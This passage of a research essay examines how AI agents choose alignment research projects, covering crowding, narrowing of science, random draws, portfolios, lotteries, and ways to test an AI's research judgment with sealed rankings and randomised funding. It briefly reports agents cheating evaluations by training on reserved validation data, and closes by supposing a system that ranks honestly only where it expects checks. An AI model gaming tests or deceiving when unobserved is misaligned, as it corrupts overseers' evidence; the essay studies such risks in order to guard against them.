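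The penalty for duplicating someone else's work may also be too small to stop scientists from choosing the same projects. Stein (2021) studied races to determine the structure of the same protein. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. A scientist who expects to keep most of the credit after losing has little reason to avoid a popular project, although the second structure may add little beyond a check on the first.

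### What would be efficient for a whole field

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt to measure how much such choices slow discovery. The researchers treated biomedical knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. In millions of articles from 30 years, they found that scientists mostly explored the area around molecules that were already central to the network. This probably serves scientists' careers, but it slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where more risk and less repetition would uncover the network faster.

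*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) explains why the age of the field matters. Cautiously sticking to popular molecules is efficient when little is known, but those molecules eventually yield most of what they can. Scientists nevertheless became more conservative as their fields grew. The researchers simulated thousands of alternative strategies and found many that would have explored mature fields much more efficiently, but at greater risk to the individual scientist.

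The model measures progress by counting newly found links, so it can't show whether those links were important. Because alignment is a young field, the model gives no strong reason yet to avoid its popular problems. But AI agents could make a small field mature quickly, and a laboratory could give them risky projects because they have no careers to protect.

### Whether AI narrows research

In the *Nature* version of their study on AI and the narrowing of science, Hao and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

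To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers so that those on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and it was shorter in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

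These figures compare AI papers with other papers. They don't show that science as a whole has shrunk, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because they describe similar methods in similar words. Most of the data predates large language models, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what AI adoption caused.

Better data can have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicted the structures of many proteins for which researchers had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. Both studies fit the explanation that researchers go where AI has data to work with, so a tool that fills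 gaps in the data can broaden research.

### What models propose and what people accept

Models differ in whether they narrow the range of ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 26 language models were given the puzzle behind a recent preprint and proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Models that answered without reasoning first gave similar hypotheses, while those that reasoned first gave hypotheses as varied as the human authors'.

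All of the models rarely proposed substantive nulls, which are hypotheses that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. One likely reason is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data.

The difference matters even though null results are rare, because one null result can save many others from the same dead end. In alignment, for example, somebody should test the prediction that a safety technique stops working on larger models. Agents that seldom think of this possibility would keep proposing improvements to the technique.

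The scientists narrowed the range further because they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. A hypothesis's probability of being true also influenced them more than twice as much as its novelty did. A varied set of AI suggestions can therefore become a narrow set of projects once people choose from it. An AI judge may not correct this, because the models tested as judges, all from 2025, rated nearly everything as fairly good and rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own.

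Other comparisons do find that AI ideas are narrower. Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader* describes an analysis by Tang and Yang of 37,802 ideas from four agent systems and six models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers from the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from. The result for reasoning models may differ because giving each model a different puzzle supplies much of the variety in advance, while agents that start from a shared reading list have to produce it themselves.

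Even setting topics by hand may not be enough to make agents' research novel. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories gave agents research topics and let them write and review studies. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, checked results well but produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

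### Agents that choose the same project

In a test of crowding that Fantl reports, Averroes Labs let 120 AI agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as concentrated as an even split over about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent number was about 890.

If 120 agents each chose at random from 60 projects, with equal odds for each project, they would cover about 52 of them, and about 119 pairs of agents would choose the same project. Choosing from 890 projects instead would roughly double the number covered, to about 112, and reduce the overlap to about eight pairs.

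For the draw, an agent divides the field into five to ten options and lists a few example projects under each. It weights each option by how promising its examples are, then draws one with a random number generator. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a concrete project. Listing options without the draw did not clearly help, since agents that listed options and then took their favourite were about as crowded as agents with no advice.

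Each agent needs its own source of real randomness. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an experiment published on a small independent site, forty copies of a Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all forty picked 37. When told to pick a number few others would, 18 of the forty chose 60, because they had all derived it from the same session identifier. When each copy had a private random token, their picks spread out about as well as dice rolls.

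In the ten-agent example, the draw is much better than crowding when attempts usually succeed, and worse when independent attempts nearly always fail. Whether to recommend the draw therefore depends on how much it lowers project quality, which Averroes Labs did not measure.

### Portfolios

A portfolio deliberately backs several different approaches at once. In the simulations in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), no strategy was best for every goal, and a mixed population of scientists did best across several goals, such as finding the truth quickly and getting reproducible results. But the simulated scientists never learned from experience or from one another, so the result supports diversity only in principle.

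Evidence from AI agents is more direct but thin. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) observes that long-running coding agents tend to settle on one broad approach and then make small edits, missing better ones. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several research plans open and decides which to develop. In a case study, the agent had to explain why separately trained image classifiers learn the same images early. It tried two rival explanations, and developing one of them raised its agreement with the reference findings from 0.689 to 0.857. It matched another research agent's quality with fewer attempts, but this evidence comes from a single task.

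A portfolio protects against shared errors only if its projects rest on different assumptions. If an oversight method can't work on more capable models, fifty projects to improve it would all fail on those models. Having different judges choose projects, or reserving part of the budget for projects the main judge scores poorly, would reduce this risk.

### Reserved exploration

Reserved exploration sets aside some effort for options that look worse at present but that nobody has tested much. The best evidence comes from structural biology. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, studied nearly a million experimental trials on more than 300,000 protein projects, of which 98% of trials failed. The laboratories' choices resembled a rule that ranks each project by

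average result so far + √(2 ln N / J),

where N is the number of trials on all projects and J the number on this one. After 1,000 trials in total, a project with 4 successes in 100 trials scores 0.04 + 0.37, or 0.41. One with no successes in 10 trials scores 1.18, so it gets the next trial. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as trials accumulate. The laboratories used a version in which the bonus also faded with time.

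In Zhuo's simulations, always choosing the project that looked best did worse in every laboratory. One major laboratory could have gained up to 28% by exploring for a set period and then committing, while others were already using the best of the practical rules tested. Perfect knowledge of each project's prospects would have nearly doubled the results. These gains depend on Zhuo's model of the laboratories being right, and Zhuo took the list of candidate projects as given.

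Training can make an AI agent explore less. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) reports that a research agent started afresh in 21.7% of episodes before training and in 5.0% after two rounds of it. For the second half of a run, the share was about 32% before training and 3% after. This drop is a problem if the agent has learned to polish the first hypothesis it finds, but not if it has learned to improve good ones. A laboratory could guard against the problem by requiring a minimum share of fresh starts.

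Exploration is harder to manage where results arrive slowly. A protein trial soon succeeds or fails, but an unexplored line of conceptual alignment research may give no clear signal for years, so the laboratory can't tell when to stop giving it the exploration bonus.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder rejects the weakest proposals and draws lots among the rest, sometimes after funding a few clear favourites. This suits reviewers who can recognise poor work but, as is often the case, can't rank good work.

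The selection model gives an estimate of how much a funder loses by drawing lots among high-scoring proposals. Suppose the funder can back a tenth of its proposals and σ is 1.5. It can either fund the top-scoring tenth or draw lots among the top fifth.

| Correlation r | Average impact, top tenth | Average impact, lottery among top fifth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.03 | 1.74 | 14% |
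| 0.6 | 3.51 | 2.62 | 26% |

Choosing by lottery therefore sacrifices little value when the judge is weak, but the loss grows as the judge improves. In return, the funder gets some protection from the judge's worst errors, because an overrated project has only an even chance of being funded. If many funders use the same AI judge, separate lotteries also keep them from all backing the same projects. A lottery can't help good ideas that the judge ranks in the bottom four fifths, so it doesn't correct a bias that leads the judge to reject unfamiliar work outright.

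### Coordination rules

A laboratory that controls all its agents can give them different projects. In the ten-agent example, this always does at least as well as a random draw, and assigning agents different broad directions also sped up the weak-to-strong project. Duplication wastes effort even when agents work together on one task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Toby Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents achieve only as much as a single agent would with three to five times the effort.

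In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), groups of agents picking papers to read chose fewer different papers and covered less of the research when they could see earlier agents' selections. Evans describes the same problem among people in *A crowded frontier*, where researchers crowd onto one frontier because news of advances spreads quickly.

Slower communication can improve results as well as variety. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex modelling problems. Participants copied a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups consistently found better solutions when their networks spread information less efficiently, probably because members could try other ideas before a decent early answer reached everyone.

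If agents shared nothing, they would keep repeating one another's failures. A laboratory could share failed attempts immediately but withhold information about which approaches are popular. This would also supply the null results that models rarely propose themselves, though nobody in these studies tested the combination.

Separate laboratories can't assign projects to one another's agents, and may not want to reveal their plans. A random draw doesn't require them to communicate, but it works only if the agents use it. In Fantl's trials, changing the title of the advice raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed it from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. None of the 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened it.

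## How to test an AI system's research judgment

The gain from letting an AI system choose projects depends on how well its scores predict what the projects achieve. Published tests compare models' judgments with experts' preferences, later publications or experimental results. They don't measure how well the scores predict what alignment projects achieve, and a model can do well on any of them without being good at choosing research.

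### Three yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | Typical wait | How a poor judge could score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Whether the model prefers what researchers prefer | Days to weeks | Learning the raters' habits |
| Later citations or adoption | Whether other researchers took up the work | Months to years | Recognising popular subjects, or remembering what happened |
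| Results of experiments | Whether the idea worked | Hours to months | Remembering published results, or exploiting the scoring |

Expert agreement is the quickest measure to collect, but it can end up testing how well a model has learned the raters' habits. In the standard version of TASTE, the model must predict a particular researcher's choice. One model that was given a researcher's earlier scores took into account that this person mostly gave 3 out of 5. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, two points above Fable 5, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Changes of this size could be noise, but they make it risky to rank models by a single version of the test.

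Citations and adoption don't depend on a few raters' habits, but they do favor popular work. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested whether language models remember highly cited papers better than others. Across 17 models, memory of a paper had a rank correlation of 0.15 with its citations, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of only about 55%. The correlation was 0.19 for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained on them, so the models had probably picked up other signs of attention. This kind of memory helps a model slightly in predicting citations, but doesn't show whether the work is good.

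Experimental results come closest to what a laboratory wants to know, but they have to be audited because agents can cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn had an auditing model examine every TasteVal run, then checked by hand whatever it flagged. The audit flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models, but a third of the invalid submissions overall came from training on data reserved for validation. An experiment also shows only whether a method worked, so a careful experiment on an unimportant question can score very well.

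### Remembered outcomes

A test on past research is fair only if the answers weren't in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes between the cutoff for information a forecaster may use and the date the model's training data ends. If a question was settled after the first date but before the second, the model may reproduce the answer from its training data instead of predicting it. Comparing scores on questions settled before and after the training data ends doesn't fully solve the problem, because part of the gap comes from legitimate differences in the model's background knowledge of each period. The paper's method estimates how much of the score comes from leaked answers and reports an adjusted score with a confidence interval.

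A model's official training cutoff is also an unreliable boundary. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies between topics and sources, so a model may know about later events in one field but not in another.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. News coverage of it mostly stops, so someone who writes test questions from later news will rarely ask about it. A question about a company is therefore a clue that the company survived. Tests built from published papers have a similar flaw, because projects that lead nowhere often produce no paper. Limiting a search tool to old documents doesn't remove every clue. In one case, a date-limited search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because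 of what happened on 6 January 2021.

Researchers have found partial ways to detect or prevent high scores that come from a model's memory of its training data. Two of the six models in *IdeaTaste* finished training before 2026 and could not have seen the papers used as the standard. They matched more of the human ideas than the later models did, so memory probably didn't raise the scores much. Wen and colleagues used 33 comparisons involving unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to verify. The safest remedy is to ask models about results that don't exist yet.

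### How many comparisons a test needs

Even a clean test can be too small. If a model scores p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A score of 60% on 92 pairs, as on TASTE, has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.24/92), or 10 percentage points either way, so it is compatible with both guessing (50%) and an accuracy of 70%.

Statisticians plan the size of a test by its power, the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. To have 80% power to tell a true accuracy of p from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

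n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent pairs.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed for 80% power | Power with 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 16% |
| 60% | 190 | 48% |
| 65% | 85 | 83% |
| 70% | 47 | 98% |

A model with a true accuracy of 60% would look no better than chance in about half of all tests with 92 pairs. Telling it apart from a model with 70% accuracy takes about 360 pairs if both models judge the same pairs and their errors are unrelated.

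TASTE's 92 pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same 50 proposals. An average pair shares a proposal with at least seven others, so a model that misjudges one proposal will tend to get several pairs wrong. If the errors on two pairs that share a proposal have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7. The margin of error would then grow from 10 points to 13, and a test with this much reuse would need about 330 pairs instead of 190.

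The effect can be large. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on all 92 pairs but only 40% on the 52 that leave out the four most repeated proposals. It must have been right on about 77% of the other 40, so its opinion of four proposals produced most of its apparent skill. Fable 5 held up much better, scoring 62% on the smaller set.

Picking the best of many models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5 improved with more thinking, which is some evidence that its score isn't just luck, but testing it on new pairs would be a better check.

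### When a model is better than the experts

Adding more pairs reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong labels. Because TASTE's labels are noisy, even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of them. Mistakes that experts share are worse, because a better judge loses points whenever it avoids one.

Suppose the experts who label 100 pairs all choose the better project in 80 and all make the same mistake in the other 20.

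| Model | Pairs it judges correctly | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts exactly | 80 | 100 |
| Corrects half of their mistakes | 90 | 90 |
| Is always right | 100 | 80 |
| Repeats their mistakes and adds 20 of its own | 60 | 80 |

Either the best or the worst model in the table could have an agreement score of 80. Training on agreement would push the perfect judge towards copying the experts.

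TASTE contains a hint of how this could arise. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' choices correlated only weakly with the models' judgments of importance (0.07 to 0.23), but more strongly with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The models may be poor judges of importance, or the researchers may have given it too little weight, but scoring models by their agreement with researchers assumes the first explanation.

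To find out whether the model or the experts judge research better, someone has to carry out projects on which they disagree. If both prefer the same project, its result can't show which is the better judge. Asking more experts wouldn't answer the question if they have the same training and assumptions.

### Forecasts sealed in advance

In an October 2026 preprint, *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia describes a way to keep such a test fair over several years and applies it to software that tries to detect biomedical topics about to grow. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the date of the information used, the full set of candidate topics, the rule for judging them, and a comparison with random draws from the same set.

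Each list has 20 topics. A topic counts as a success, or "champion" in Gracia's terms, if its yearly publications at least triple within about three years and reach at least 100. It counts as a failure if they fall by at least 30%. The forecaster computes a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records it with a timestamp on the Bitcoin blockchain. The forecaster can then keep the list secret until it is scored, but can't change it without detection. The record proves only that the list existed by that date.

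The comparison with random draws matters most, as Gracia's results for 2017 to 2022 show. Six lists of 20 topics give 120 places.

| How the 120 places were filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the detector | 85 | 3 |
| By a perfect forecaster | 114 | not given |

The detector seems to do 47 times better than picking at random from all topics, but it does 3.2 times better than picking at random from its own candidates. Most of the larger figure comes from narrowing the field to candidates that were already much more likely to grow. Narrowing the field may also take skill, but ranking the candidates is a different skill, and using both comparisons separates the two. Similarly, an AI judge that gets only proposals from excellent researchers will pick many successes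 even if it picks at random.

These results are retrospective, and Gracia knew the outcomes when developing the detector. Gracia reports two examples of how easily this inflates a score. Choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the results gave 88 successes on an earlier version of the test, compared with 82 when choosing blind. A revision to the detector also looked good until Gracia found that its validation had used data from years after the forecasts.

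Gracia has a financial interest in the company that owns the detector and sells its lists. The company hasn't published how the detector works or how it selects candidates, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The real test will be six sealed lists, five due to be judged in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Only two of them use exactly the version that produced the 85 successes. Five start from the same date, so they aren't independent evidence.

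The protocol also can't fix a poor outcome measure. A topic can grow because it is fashionable. When Gracia checked 125 drug molecules, the early strength of the detector's signal didn't distinguish the 109 that survived from the 16 that were abandoned (AUC 0.496, where guessing gives 0.5). A test of alignment research needs an assessment of the results themselves.

### A randomised test for alignment research

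Combining sealed rankings with real experiments would give a direct test. It could run as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred proposals, remove any that are dangerous or impossible, and close the list.
2. Have the model and a panel of experts rank every proposal separately. Seal both rankings, together with the model's version and instructions.
3. Draw projects to fund at random from every part of the rankings, with extra draws where the model and the experts disagree.
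4. Give the projects similar budgets, and keep the rankings from the people or agents who carry them out.
5. Have several researchers score the results at dates fixed in advance, without knowing how anyone ranked the proposals or who wrote them.

Testing a ranking requires funding some low-ranked projects, because you can't tell how well it works from the outcomes of its top picks alone, a problem known as range restriction. Existing funding lotteries mostly leave out low-ranked projects. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), funders such as the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand draw only among proposals above a quality threshold.

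Proposals don't need equal chances of being funded, as long as the organisers know what the chances are. Suppose a funder has 200 proposals and funds 20 of the model's top 40 and 20 of the other 160, choosing at random within each group. Six projects from the top group succeed, and two from the rest. Each funded project represents two proposals in the top group and eight in the rest, so the funder would estimate 12 successes among the top 40 and 16 among the other 160. By these estimates, the top 40 succeed at three times the rate of the others, yet more than half of all the successes are among the lower-ranked proposals. The estimates would be very uncertain with only eight observed successes, but a funder that backed only the top 40 couldn't estimate the successes among the rest.

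Conference records offer an easy preliminary test of an AI judge, which could pick papers from those rejected and have its picks compared with a lottery's. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR to compare rules for accepting a few more. A "golden ticket" lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. Wang approximated it by ranking papers on how far their highest score stood out. When the number of extra papers was set at 10% of the year's accepted papers, this did about as well as a lottery. Taking the papers with the next-best average scores did better, by 7.75 citation percentile points. The comparison measures success only by citations and covers only the 70% of rejected papers that Wang could trace.

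Wang describes a rare case of American grants going to projects below the usual funding line. Extra money from the 2009 Recovery Act let one NIH institute fund 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects funded in the ordinary way. This suggests that a test that funds projects below the line need not waste most of its money, though it doesn't prove the two groups were equally good.

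### Cost and delay

The number of projects determines most of the cost. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, point out that a call with 100 applications, four reviews per application and a 10% success rate yields 400 reviews to study but only ten funded projects. They consider exceptional advances an especially impractical outcome to study because they are rare and take years to recognise.

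A small trial can leave it unclear whether an effect is positive or negative. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared short-listed health researchers in New Zealand who won or lost a funding lottery. With 88 researchers followed for an average of 3.8 years, the estimated effect of funding on publications ranged from a 33% fall to a 39% rise. The trial measured the effect of funding rather than the quality of anyone's judgment, but a test of judgment with 88 projects could easily be just as inconclusive.

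The test also needs more projects when the scoring is less reliable. Suppose the model's ranking has a true correlation of 0.3 with the value of the results, and two blind scorers' ratings correlate at 0.3, roughly as conference reviewers' do. The table shows how many randomly drawn projects give 80% power to detect that the ranking is better than chance.

| Scorers per project | Correlation the test would observe | Projects needed |
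|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 | 290 |
| Five | 0.25 | 125 |
| Perfect scoring | 0.30 | 85 |

Adding four readers per project takes far fewer resources than running 165 more projects. But extra readers don't correct mistakes that all the scorers share, so some of the scoring should rely on checks such as whether another team can reproduce the result.

A project in Anthropic's Fellows Program takes two people four months and has a computing budget of at least $15,000 a month. Running 125 such projects would cost at least $7.5 million in computing and take more than 80 person-years of work. By contrast, 125 short projects run by agents would cost about $35,000, based on the $282 average cost of a TasteVal run with Claude Opus 5.5. A sensible plan would start with the short projects, then use a smaller number of full-length ones to check whether the findings also hold in them. The agents' skill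 would affect the results of the short projects, since a good idea can fail because an agent carried it out badly.

A funder that already supports many projects could spread the test over several rounds. In the earlier selection model (r = 0.3 and σ = 1.5), a project drawn at random has about half the expected impact of one from the top-scoring tenth. Drawing a third of the projects at random would therefore reduce the programme's expected impact by about 17%. The British Academy has extended its trial of partial randomisation, partly to learn about longer-term outcomes.

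Delay is the harder problem, because models change faster than projects finish. Scores at six months would show whether the experiments worked, and scores at two years whether anyone built on them. If experimental taste kept doubling every three months, the two-year scores would describe a model eight doublings behind the newest one. Having newer models rank the old proposals wouldn't be a fair test, since they may have read the results. The funder would need to seal new rankings in each round and include an older model for comparison.

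### What would count as success

Gracia writes down in advance what each possible outcome will mean, including the outcome where the detector has no skill. Anyone designing an alignment test should do the same.

If the model's top choices do no better than random draws from the same proposals, in a test large enough to detect a useful advantage, a lottery would serve the laboratory just as well. If they beat random draws but experts do better on disputed projects, the model could screen large numbers of proposals for people to choose from. A laboratory would have good grounds to let the model lead only if it also did better than the experts on disputed projects. Showing that it is right in 60% of disputed pairs would take about 190 pairs, and so up to 380 projects. The model should also beat simple rules, such as choosing the most popular topic or the proposal most similar to recent papers.

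The organisers should count harmful failures, such as projects that make an unsafe technique look safe, separately from successes, because an average score would hide them. Some of these failures will appear only when people apply the technique to more capable models, possibly after the last scoring date. Conceptual proposals may never produce a result that scorers can check, so a good record on experiments wouldn't justify letting the model choose among conceptual proposals.

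A system with aims of its own might rank proposals honestly where it expects someone to check and dishonestly elsewhere. Funding proposals at random offers some protection because the system can't know which ones people will carry out, but it doesn't help with proposals whose results nobody can score.
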